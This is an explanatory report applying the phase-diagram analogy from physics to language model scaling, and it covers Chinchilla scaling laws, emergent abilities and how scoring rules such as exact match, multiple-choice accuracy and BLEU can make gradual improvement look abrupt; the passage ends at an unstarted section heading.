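# Phase diagrams of language model capabilities across scale and training settings

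## What a phase diagram of capabilities would show

A phase diagram charts the states a system takes under different conditions. In the best-known one, for water, temperature runs along one axis and pressure along the other, and lines divide the plane into regions of ice, liquid and vapour. A phase diagram of capabilities would do the same for large language models, the text-predicting neural networks that underlie chatbots and coding agents. Its axes would be the choices developers make in training, such as model size and the amount of text, and its regions would show what a model trained at each point can do.

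Nobody has drawn a full map of this kind for large language models. Researchers have drawn parts of one, mostly with small networks on artificial tasks. Much of the interest comes from reports that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns in an explainer on these reports that a dangerous ability that appeared abruptly could leave too little time for safeguards. With a reliable map, a developer could see how close a planned model lies to a boundary. Such a map is hard to draw, partly because several different things can make a performance curve look steep.

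### From water to language models

Ice heated at atmospheric pressure crosses two phase boundaries, melting at 0°C and turning to vapour at 100°C. Below about 612 pascals, less than a hundredth of atmospheric pressure, it turns straight into vapour. At very high pressure the ice still melts, but the liquid never boils, because the boundary between liquid and vapour ends at a critical point. IAPWS, the international association that sets reference values for water and steam, gives the temperature of that point as 647.096 kelvin (about 374°C). Past it, a dense fluid thins continuously into a gas-like one. Heating ice at only one of these pressures would therefore show only part of what heating does.

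Physicists tell phases apart by a measured quantity called an order parameter. *Theories of Matter* (Kadanoff, 2010) explains that for liquid and vapour, it is the density minus its value at the critical point. This difference is positive in the liquid and negative in the vapour. The density jumps when water boils, and the jump shrinks to zero as the temperature and pressure approach the critical point. Each part of this description has a counterpart in language models.

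| Term | Water | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Control parameter: a quantity the experimenter sets | Temperature, pressure | Parameter count, token count, learning rate |
| Order parameter: a measured quantity that identifies the phase | Density | Accuracy on a task |
| Phase: a region of settings with the same qualitative behaviour | Ice, liquid, vapour | All models solve the task, or all fail it |
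| Phase boundary: the line or surface between two phases | The boiling line | The settings at which failure gives way to success |
| Threshold: the crossing point when one control parameter varies and the rest stay fixed | The boiling point at one pressure | The parameter count at which success begins, for one dataset and recipe |

The analogy with water is imperfect because a few quantities determine water's state in equilibrium, whatever its history, while developers stop training a network long before it reaches anything like equilibrium. The outcome of training also depends partly on the seed, the random number that sets a run's starting weights, the order of its data, or both. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds can end up in different phases, so a phase diagram for language models needs to give a success probability at each point, which is the share of seeds that produce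 a model able to do the task.

### The axes, and why one is not enough

The two most obvious axes are the number of parameters N, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and the number of training tokens D, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Together they determine most of the cost. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, roughly two to compute a prediction and four to work out how to correct it, so the total compute is

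C ≈ 6ND.

Many published plots use C as their only horizontal axis, which puts models that lie far apart on the map at the same horizontal position. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ operations, as does training a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens or a 700-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens. These models have 20, 2,000 and 0.2 tokens per parameter, and they may not have the same capabilities. Real models also vary in this ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the early flagships GPT-3 and Gopher at one to two tokens per parameter and the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla at 20, and notes that developers now often go far above Chinchilla's ratio to get a small model that is cheap to run.

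Other choices add further axes. Developers set the data mixture, including the mixing ratio (the share of the data that comes from one chosen source) and the task frequency (how often examples of one task occur). They also set the learning rate, which scales each correction to the weights; the weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero; and the initialisation, which is the scale and pattern of the random starting weights. After pretraining, the long first stage of text prediction, developers adjust the model with worked examples or rewards in post-training. The useful pair of axes depends on the question. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, sketches one diagram with the fraction of data and the strength of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions, such as weight decay) as axes, and suggests context length and training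 compute for other tasks. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead plots two measured properties of a network's internal representations, with the training step as the control parameter.

A plot of capability against any one of these quantities is a slice through the phase diagram, like heating ice at a single pressure, and it can miss a phase altogether. Any threshold it shows also depends on the settings held fixed. For example, the parameter count at which a task becomes solvable may change if the data contain ten times as many examples of the task. If a boundary between phases ends somewhere, as water's boiling line does, capability will jump along a path that crosses the boundary but change gradually along one that goes around its end.

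Anyone drawing a two-dimensional map must also decide how to handle the settings that are not on its axes. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) varies the training hyperparameters as well as N and D, but keeps only the lowest-loss run at each pair of N and D before fitting a surface. This is sensible for planning a well-tuned run. A map made this way shows what a well-tuned run can reach at each point, and a run with a poor learning rate may fall well short of that.

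### Smooth loss and sudden skills

One quantity already has something close to a map. During pretraining a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it: about 0.7 if the probability was one half, about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Pretraining loss is the average of this penalty over unseen text, so lower is better. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, modelled the final losses of their training runs, more than 400 in all, with the formula

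L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^a + B/D^b.

L₀ is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having finitely many parameters, and it shrinks as the model grows. The third is the loss added by having finite data. A, B and the exponents a and b are positive constants found by fitting.

The formula also shows how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Minimising L while holding C = 6ND fixed gives a best parameter count that grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and a best token count that grows as C^(a/(a+b)). The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore scales as C^((a−b)/(a+b)), as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives, and it changes little because the fitted a and b are close. With the growth exponents that *Agentic Large Language Models* reports, about 0.45 for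 parameters and 0.55 for tokens, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the best ratio by a factor of only 1.6. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this nearly constant ratio.

The formula's constants are specific to one training recipe. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to models that generate text by gradual refinement instead of word by word, and recommends 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as the Chinchilla rule, with a correspondingly smaller model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as compute increased beyond that of the runs used to fit it.

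This law gives a map with contour lines and no boundaries. Its smoothness is partly built in, because a sum of two power laws cannot jump. The evidence that loss changes smoothly is therefore how closely measured losses follow the law. Within the range of the fit, they follow it closely enough for developers to use it in planning.

Performance on individual tasks can improve suddenly. In CSET's example, models did poorly at three-digit addition until, at a certain scale, their scores rose sharply. In 2022 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, collected many such cases and called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. That definition would also cover slow improvement, but the group meant that the change is sudden and that extrapolation from smaller models would not have predicted it. This report uses "emergent ability" in that fuller sense.

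A model's average loss can fall smoothly even when it learns a skill suddenly. Suppose one task accounts for one token in a million, and the loss on those tokens suddenly drops from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.000005, which is far too little to see. Zhao describes a model of learning based on this idea. In it, a network acquires many separate skills, the common ones first, and the total loss stays smooth because each skill contributes so little to it. Theories of how a network divides its limited capacity among tasks start from a similar idea.

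Many abilities improve gradually with scale instead of appearing suddenly. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) examines whether models learn to avoid phrasings that sound wrong because speakers regularly use a competing form, such as "explain me this" instead of "explain this to me". Across Pythia, a family of open models, sensitivity to this pattern rose continuously from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, following a power law with an adjusted R² of 0.993. A phase diagram of capabilities would therefore show gradual change in some regions, even if it showed abrupt transitions elsewhere.

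### Why a finite network has no perfectly sharp boundary

In physics a phase transition is a point where some quantity changes in a strictly non-smooth way. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, sets out why no finite system can have one. The equilibrium properties of a material follow from its free energy,

F = −T ln Σ e^(−H/T),

where T is the temperature, H is the energy of one arrangement of the particles, and the sum runs over all arrangements. Each term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature. A finite sum of such terms is smooth and positive too, and so its logarithm is smooth. Only an infinite sum can produce a jump or a kink. The point was still contentious in 1937, when the chairman of a meeting in the Netherlands put to a vote whether the formula could account for a sharp transition.

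The boiling of water is a practically sharp transition because a kettle holds an enormous number of molecules. Transitions in smaller systems are more gradual. In a magnet with few atoms, the magnetisation changes smoothly from negative to positive as the outside field reverses. Adding atoms steepens this curve, but it would become a true jump only with infinitely many atoms.

The order parameter can change in three ways. In a first-order transition, it jumps from one value to another in the limit of infinite size. In a continuous, or second-order, transition, it starts to change at a definite point but does not jump. A crossover is a fast change that stays smooth however large the system becomes.

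Neural networks can show first-order transitions, second-order transitions and crossovers. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied a one-layer network that learns to copy the preceding token, using the amount of training data as the control parameter. The network uses attention, which mixes information between positions in a text. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the loss dropped abruptly at around 300 training examples, which their theory identifies as a first-order transition. With a simplified linear version, a second-order transition came early, and the copying pattern then formed through a slow crossover. The physics applies almost directly here because the theory sums over possible weights much as Kadanoff's formula sums over arrangements, and it too becomes exact only in a limit of large size. The correspondence is looser for an ordinary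 training run of a large model, where "phase transition" often describes only how a curve looks.

### Three readings of a steep curve

When accuracy on a task stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply, the scoring rule may be responsible. Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as right only if every token matches the reference. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right independently with probability p, its exact-match score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. A continuous metric, which changes gradually with the model's probabilities, would show steady progress. The usual choice is the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives its tokens. Pooling easy and hard questions in one benchmark can also distort a curve, as Zhao notes, because losses on one group can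 hide gains on the other for a while. If measurement explains the jump, the underlying skill has no boundary, although a user who needs the whole answer right still experiences a threshold.

A steep curve can also be a rounded phase transition, the finite-size version of something that would be sharp in the limit. One curve cannot establish this, since a crossover can be just as steep at any single size. The test is to repeat the measurement at several sizes. Near a true transition, Zhao's monograph proposes, accuracy should approximately follow

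A = F((λ − λ_c) · s^(1/ν)),

where λ is the control parameter, λ_c its value at the boundary, s the size of the system, F a fixed curve and ν a positive constant. The width of the transition then shrinks in proportion to s^(−1/ν), whereas a crossover keeps a finite width. For language models there is a practical catch. The usual plot puts model size on the horizontal axis, which leaves no separate size to vary. The test needs a second control parameter, such as task frequency, swept at each of several model sizes.

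The third possibility is that the network has formed a new internal mechanism, a way of computing the answer that smaller or less trained models lack. Output scores alone cannot show whether this has happened. Zhao asks for a component inside the network that predicts the ability, and for interventions showing that disabling the component removes the ability and restoring its activity brings the ability back. The mechanism's parts may develop gradually over a long stretch of training in which accuracy hardly changes.

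The readings can be true at the same time. In Lavie and colleagues' copying network, a new attention pattern forms and the change is a first-order transition. Scoring that network by exact match on long sequences would have made the curve even steeper.

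## Thresholds across released model families, and whether scoring creates them

Developers often use one recipe to train a family of models of different sizes. Giving every model in a family the same test is the cheapest way to look for capability thresholds, because the models are already trained. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined emergent abilities and collected dozens of such comparisons. Its plots set off a dispute over how much of the steepness in the curves comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

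### Where scores left chance

The survey covered GPT-3 from OpenAI, LaMDA and PaLM from Google, Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind, and a model family from Anthropic. Its main plots use few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples before a new question and the model answers with its weights unchanged. Wei and colleagues looked for tasks on which a family did no better than guessing up to some size, but did much better beyond it. Four of their cases follow, with compute in arithmetic operations.

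| Task | Family | Largest model near chance | First model above chance | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10²² | 13 billion, 2.3 × 10²² | 1.9 |
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion, 8.5 × 10²¹ | 70 billion, 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 |
| TruthfulQA: truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10²² | 280 billion, 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 |
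| Word in Context: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | PaLM | 62 billion, 2.9 × 10²³ | 540 billion, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 |

The last column shows how loosely these comparisons locate a threshold. The Gopher family has no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so its TruthfulQA threshold could lie anywhere in a 43-fold range of compute. A gradual rise across that range would produce the same two scores as a sudden jump.

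A model can also score above chance and still get most answers wrong. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites figures from Ganguli and colleagues showing that GPT-3 got about 1% of three-digit additions right at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The table above puts the threshold at 13 billion, where the model still got more than 90% wrong.

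Compute alone does not determine the threshold either. On one of the arithmetic tests, from a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks called BIG-bench, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored above chance after 2.3 × 10²² training operations. A 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model trained with the same compute stayed near zero, and LaMDA's score rose only at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. The GPT-3 model had trained on about 23 tokens per parameter, and the smaller LaMDA model on fewer than five. The two families also differed in their data and other details, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

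A flat curve is equally hard to interpret, because it shows only that the threshold, if there is one, lies beyond the largest model in the family. GPT-3 failed to beat chance on Word in Context even at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

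Wei and colleagues warned that these thresholds were not fixed properties of the tasks and that better data could lower them. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, the largest LaMDA and GPT-3 models, with 137 and 175 billion parameters, scored near chance, while the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above it with less compute than either. They suggested that PaLM may have done better partly because its training data had a larger share of multilingual text and code, and partly because it split numbers into digits. Similarly, fine-tuning on written instructions harmed models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped at 68 billion, but another group soon got the benefit from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. The figures in the table therefore apply to models from 2020 to 2022 and shouldn't be used to estimate the size a developer would need today.

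Changing the prompt can also move a threshold. Lu and colleagues, as summarised by Berti and colleagues, tested four model families on 22 tasks without solved examples in the prompt. Scores stayed close to guessing on all but two tasks, one that relied on memory and one that relied on grammar. Some of the thresholds of 2022 may therefore mark the size at which a model can learn a task from examples, rather than the size at which it gains the skill the test is named after.

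Deciding which curves count as sudden took some judgement. Two of Wei's co-authors sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand. They listed 25 on which performance first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA, and nearly 60 that improved smoothly. They found no kind of task that was clearly more prone to jumps. Arithmetic and mathematics, the source of the earliest examples, had a fairly low share of jumps. They classified a task about the periodic table as smooth, although the BIG-bench team had cited it as an example of sudden improvement.

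### How all-or-nothing scoring bends a curve

The best-known objection is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), which proposes that models improve smoothly with size and that the scoring rule makes this improvement look like a jump.

Their argument begins with the loss per token on the task. Suppose that it falls as a power of the parameter count N, so that it equals (c/N)^k for some positive constants c and k. Since loss is a negative log probability, the probability of the correct token is

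p = exp(−(c/N)^k),

which rises smoothly towards 1. If errors on different tokens are independent, exact match accepts an answer of L tokens with probability

A = p^L = exp(−L(c/N)^k).

A scorer could instead count the wrong tokens. Token edit distance does roughly this by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the answer, and it averages about L(1 − p). The two scores behave very differently for a ten-token answer.

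| Probability of each token, p | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first two rows the model has eliminated two errors in five, and the exact-match score has hardly moved.

A small test makes the flat part look even flatter. On 100 questions, a model with p = 0.5 will get 0.1 answers right on average and has a 91% chance of getting none. Its plotted score is then zero, the same as for a model that has learned nothing. The test would need about 3,000 questions for the model to have a 95% chance of getting at least one right.

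Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. If a model's errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely correct than p^L predicts, and the distortion is weaker. The formula still matches the general shape of the published curves.

Because L(c/N)^k equals (c′/N)^k with c′ = c·L^(1/k), increasing the answer length L slides the accuracy curve towards larger models without changing its shape on a logarithmic axis. The transition is a crossover, since its width on that axis does not shrink as L grows. The curves for short answers look gentler in many plots because their flat stretch lies at sizes too small to appear. The threshold also moves with answer length, whereas a boundary in the model itself should stay at one size, provided the longer answers need no extra skill.

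The GPT-3 addition scores fit this picture well. The scores of 1%, 8% and 80% have negative logarithms of 4.6, 2.5 and 0.22, which are the implied losses on a whole answer. If the smallest model has 6.7 billion parameters, as in Wei's table, the implied loss falls as N^−0.91 up to 13 billion parameters and as N^−0.93 from there to 175 billion. A single power law fits all three points almost exactly, so the rise from 8% to 80% doesn't require a break in the trend. However, three points are a weak test of a curve with two free constants. An exponent of 0.9 is also much larger than those in the laws for pretraining loss, so addition was improving unusually fast even if it never jumped.

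### Tests on arithmetic, benchmarks and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available from OpenAI, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose steeply with model size. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, they improved steadily with size. With more test questions, the researchers found that even the smallest models were right more often than chance, and that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as expected from p^L.

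Berti and colleagues dispute this reading. They point out that edit distance ignores the size of a mistake. For 4237 + 5487, the answer 2724 has only one wrong token but is 7,000 below the correct sum, 9724. They also note that accuracy still climbs from under 10% to nearly 100% between about 10 and 100 billion parameters, and that a logarithmic vertical axis makes this climb look less steep.

The complaint about edit distance has some force. Edit distance measures how many digits are right, but a model can get some digits right without being able to add. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a rough estimate often gives the first. The number of correct digits can therefore rise steadily even if models learn the full procedure, including carrying, only at large sizes. The complaint about the axis is weaker, because the power law above produces the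 same kind of climb without a break. The larger difficulty is that a plot of only four models can't prove smoothness any more than it can prove a jump, and most of the improvement took place in the gap between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters.

The second test looked at BIG-bench as a whole. If abilities really appear suddenly, Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned, the jumps should show up under any reasonable metric. They measured suddenness with a score that the BIG-bench team had devised, which divides the total change across a family by the typical change from one size to the next:

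(highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps),

with a minus sign if performance falls with size. Of the 39 metrics that BIG-bench tasks prefer, at most five showed any possible emergent abilities. In the hand-labelled data, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

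This test's strictness depends on its cut-off. Berti and colleagues report that the team required a score above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, although most people would call that a jump. The 92% figure would be striking if few tasks used those two metrics but much less so if most did, so it needs a comparison with how often BIG-bench uses them overall. Schaeffer and colleagues note that chance could also produce steep curves. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten families, there are close to 90,000 possible combinations, and some would look sudden by luck.

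A more direct check used LaMDA, whose outputs were available. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, the jumps disappeared when the researchers rescored the same outputs with the Brier score. For a two-way question, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in small image networks, where nobody had reported any. Autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, had a reconstruction error that fell smoothly as they grew. When the researchers counted only the images rebuilt to within a fixed error, the count rose sharply at a certain size. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly when scored on single images, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they had to get several in a row right. These experiments show that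 a scoring rule can produce a steep curve by itself. They don't show whether scoring produced the steep curves of language models, and that claim rests on the arithmetic and BIG-bench results.

Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more careful, stating that language models may well have emergent abilities and that some already claimed appear to be products of the analysis. It also allows that some abilities may arrive abruptly while others only seem to.

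### Why multiple-choice scores hide what a model has learned

The p^L argument does not apply to picking an option, which doesn't require a long string of tokens. Wei and colleagues therefore considered scoring at best a partial explanation, since many of their steep curves came from classification tasks. But choosing the most probable option also imposes a hard cut-off. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the calculation from the model's probabilities to the final score in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

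Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability the model gives the correct option out of everything it could write next. The testing software then discards all continuations except the listed options, rescales the options' probabilities to add up to 1, and takes the most probable option as the model's answer. Both the rescaling and the final choice depend on the wrong options. Suppose the correct one of four options has a rescaled probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model scores a point, but if one of them has the whole remaining 0.6, it scores nothing. Loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. The correct option's probability guarantees the point only when it is more than half.

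The team measured how much this matters using five model families and a dozen well-known benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute within each family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 on about 90% of questions. When the team rescaled the correct answer's probability relative to the listed options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result to a Brier score changed little, and converting it to accuracy weakened the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

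Larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, probably because they get better at identifying plausible answers. At any given probability for the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions does not remove the effect of this variation on the score. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes a question's score only when one of them was close to overtaking the right answer, so shifts in opposite directions need not cancel.

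Wei and colleagues had seen a sign of this in 2022. On three multiple-choice tasks from BIG-bench, the average log probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as LaMDA grew, then separated at about the size where accuracy began to rise sharply. Loss on the right answer had already been improving at much smaller sizes.

The threshold on a single question is therefore the model size at which the right option overtakes the strongest wrong one. Rewriting the wrong options could move this threshold without any change to the models. How sharply accuracy rises on a whole benchmark depends on how widely the thresholds are spread across its questions. Zhao describes a pass-or-fail benchmark as the probability that a hidden continuous score exceeds a cut-off. Here the hidden score is the right option's lead over the strongest wrong option, and the cut-off is zero. Suppose that leads are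 normally distributed across questions, and that the average lead rises steadily from −1 to +1 as models grow. If the standard deviation is 2, accuracy rises from 31% to 69%. If it is 0.5, because the questions are alike in difficulty, accuracy rises from 2% to 98%. Only the second benchmark seems to have a threshold, although the models improve at the same rate on both.

These results qualify the advice to replace accuracy with a continuous metric. The Brier score is continuous, and using it removed the jumps in LaMDA's performance, but it is no easier to predict from compute than the rescaled probability it is calculated from. A score can change gradually with the model's probabilities and still depend on things that loss does not measure.

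### Averages that cancel opposite trends

A benchmark's average can also stay flat while the models change substantially. On a four-option test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, a small model might get 35% of the easy questions and 15% of the hard ones, a medium one 45% and 5%, and a larger one 35% and 15% again. All three average 25%, the same as guessing. If the next model gets 60% and 40%, the average jumps to 50%.

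In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) found a similar pattern in real models. They tested 56 models on MMLU and five BIG-bench tasks. They rescaled each model's probabilities to sum to 1 over the listed options, then scored each question as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct option. They ranked questions by how well the models below the apparent threshold did on them, and split MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups.

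On the easiest groups of questions, scores rose with compute, then fell, then rose again. On the hardest groups, they fell at first and rose later. The two trends roughly offset each other at low compute. The overall score began rising sharply at about the point where scores on the easy questions began their final rise, since scores on both easy and hard questions were then improving.

The hard questions show how more training can make a model worse for a while. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The answer is "cold to hot without external energy". On average the smaller models gave that option 18% and "hot to cold without external energy" 29%, which would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse than one that guesses. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest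 double descent, a known pattern in which test error first falls, then rises as a larger network overfits, then falls again. This explanation is more tentative, because "easy" here means only that small models did well. One of the questions in the easiest group asks what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935, and small models may have leaned towards the right options for no good reason.

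To forecast the rise, Wu and Lo fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two. On three datasets, this predicted the later increase better than fitting an S-shaped curve to overall accuracy. They chose the form of each curve after seeing the pattern and identified the threshold by eye, so the method still needs to be tested on an ability that has not yet appeared. Their results do show that the separate trends can predict a rise while average performance is still flat.

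Splitting up the questions did not explain every jump. With the continuous score, performance on a set of Persian reading questions improved smoothly overall, but performance on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

Pooling models can hide a threshold, just as pooling questions can. Berti and colleagues describe work by Sun and Wang (2025), who analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. They found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, only gradual and sometimes wavy curves. This is good evidence against a universal size at which an ability such as mathematics appears, but weaker evidence about any one training recipe. If ten recipes each had a sudden jump at a different size between 1 and 10 billion parameters, their average score would still rise gradually.

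### Breaks that remain under continuous scores

Wei and colleagues had already tried other metrics in 2022 on three BIG-bench tasks with written answers. The jumps remained under every metric BIG-bench supplied, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlap with a reference answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that partial credit does not make a score gradual. BLEU multiplies the rates at which runs of one, two, three and four tokens match the reference and takes a root, so an answer with no matching run of four scores zero. In their simulations, BLEU and ROUGE both dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, so a jump under BLEU is weak evidence of an abrupt change in the model.

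Other findings also raise the question of what else the score depends on. Du and colleagues, who related thresholds to pretraining loss, trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. Berti and colleagues report that the jumps on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark persisted under two continuous scores, the Brier score and the probability of the correct choice. But the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, as do Wu and Lo's MMLU score and any probability rescaled to the listed options. A break in these scores could come from a change in the probabilities of the wrong options, without a break in what the model has learned about the right one.

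| Score | What can steepen it, apart from a change in the model's grasp of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the right answer | Very little |
| Probability of the right answer | Equal gains in log-likelihood give ever larger gains in probability |
| Probability among listed options, Brier score | Shifts in probability among the wrong options |
| BLEU | A score of zero without a matching run of four tokens |
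| Multiple-choice accuracy | A cut-off at the strongest wrong option |
| Exact match | Every token has to be right |

Even a plain probability can rise sharply while the log-likelihood rises steadily. If the log-likelihood of a token rises in equal steps from −6 to 0, its probability goes from 0.2% to 0.7%, 2%, 5%, 14%, 37% and 100%. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in correct-token probability both during training and across model sizes. This rules out exact-match scoring as the cause, but does not by itself rule out a steady rise in log-likelihood. The paper also reports that altering a few of the network's attention heads could bring out an ability early, which is evidence that does not depend on the metric.

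Results for log-likelihood are mixed. Wei and colleagues measured loss on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's score had jumped. On all six, loss was already falling at sizes where accuracy or exact match had not yet improved, so the smaller models were learning something about the tasks and the jump did not start from nothing. On the three tasks with written answers, loss also began to fall more steeply at about the size where the score jumped. Smooth improvement that only looked sudden because of the scoring would not produce this steeper fall.

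*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar, and tracks the log-likelihood of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one during training. For most grammatical patterns, this margin generally grew over the same stretch of training in which accuracy rose, while overall training loss fell smoothly. The transitions were therefore visible in a continuous score, and they happened at different times for different patterns. But the margin could have grown without jumping, so the result fits a fast crossover as well as a sharp boundary. Berti and colleagues also describe repeated runs whose results fell into two separate groups even on a continuous score, which is harder to explain by smooth change.

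### When only a whole answer counts

*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Windows on Theory, gives a different reply. It accepts the mathematics of the mirage argument but denies that this makes the threshold unreal. The post compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows steadily with practice, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost one within a short period. If the athlete's task is to clear hurdles, the chance of clearing them is the relevant measure.

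Many useful tasks are like this. A chain of reasoning fails if one step goes wrong and the rest builds on it, and a program with one wrong line may not run. A user who needs the whole answer gains nothing from a model that gets 70% of the tokens right. Likewise, for someone worried about a dangerous ability that takes many steps, the p^L curve describes the risk, and the smooth curve of p is useful mainly as a warning.

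How useful a warning is depends on whether anyone knows what to measure. For addition, the parts to measure are the digits of the answer. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found smooth improvement in GPT-3's arithmetic, where the answer is known and anyone can mark it token by token. For a research project or a cyberattack, people may be unable to list the steps and their success rates until a model has completed the whole task. Windows on Theory concludes that a developer could predict a model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it would solve.

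The mirage argument, that sudden jumps come from the choice of metric, helps forecast a jump only if forecasters choose a gradual metric beforehand, have enough test questions to measure small models with it, and know how to convert its scores back into success at the task. Sampling many answers to each question can make the measurements precise enough. The conversion is harder because it requires knowing how errors actually depend on one another, rather than assuming they are independent.

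### What a change of metric can prove

If accuracy is flat up to some model size while the log-likelihood of the right answer improves steadily over the same range, then the smaller models differ from one another in ways that bear on the task, and learning starts before accuracy rises. If the steady trend also continues through the threshold, and the scoring rule turns that trend into the observed accuracy curve, the threshold can be explained without a sudden change in the models. GPT-3's arithmetic results come close to meeting this standard, but they cover only a small number of model sizes.

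Models of different sizes may compute their answers in different ways even if the curve across sizes is smooth. Log-likelihood is usually averaged over many questions and tokens. If models master these abruptly but at different sizes, the average will be smooth, just as overall pretraining loss can hide the sudden learning of one skill. A new mechanism may also gradually replace an old one with little sign of the change in any score. To check for such changes, researchers need to examine scores on individual questions and then the network's internal computations.

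If the jump also appears in the log-likelihood, scoring is unlikely to be the cause, but other explanations remain. The family may have no models in the range where the change happened, or its larger models may have been trained on more or different data. For example, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model was trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, while the 7.1-billion-parameter model was trained on about 200 billion. The jump might also have appeared elsewhere with a different random seed. Even a change that is steep in every metric may be a crossover rather than a phase transition.

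A smooth scoring formula, such as raising p to the power L, can make a curve steeper, but it cannot make a continuous curve discontinuous or move a real discontinuity to a different model size. This helps to distinguish thresholds created by scoring from those in the models. If the midpoint of a rise shifts when the test requires longer answers, as it did in GPT-3's arithmetic, the scoring is at least part of the cause. If the midpoint stays at one size for every answer length and every kind of score, the change is much more likely to lie in the models. Few released families have enough sizes to apply this test well, because a shift smaller than the gap between two neighbouring models cannot be detected.

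## Parameter count, compute or loss as the scale axis

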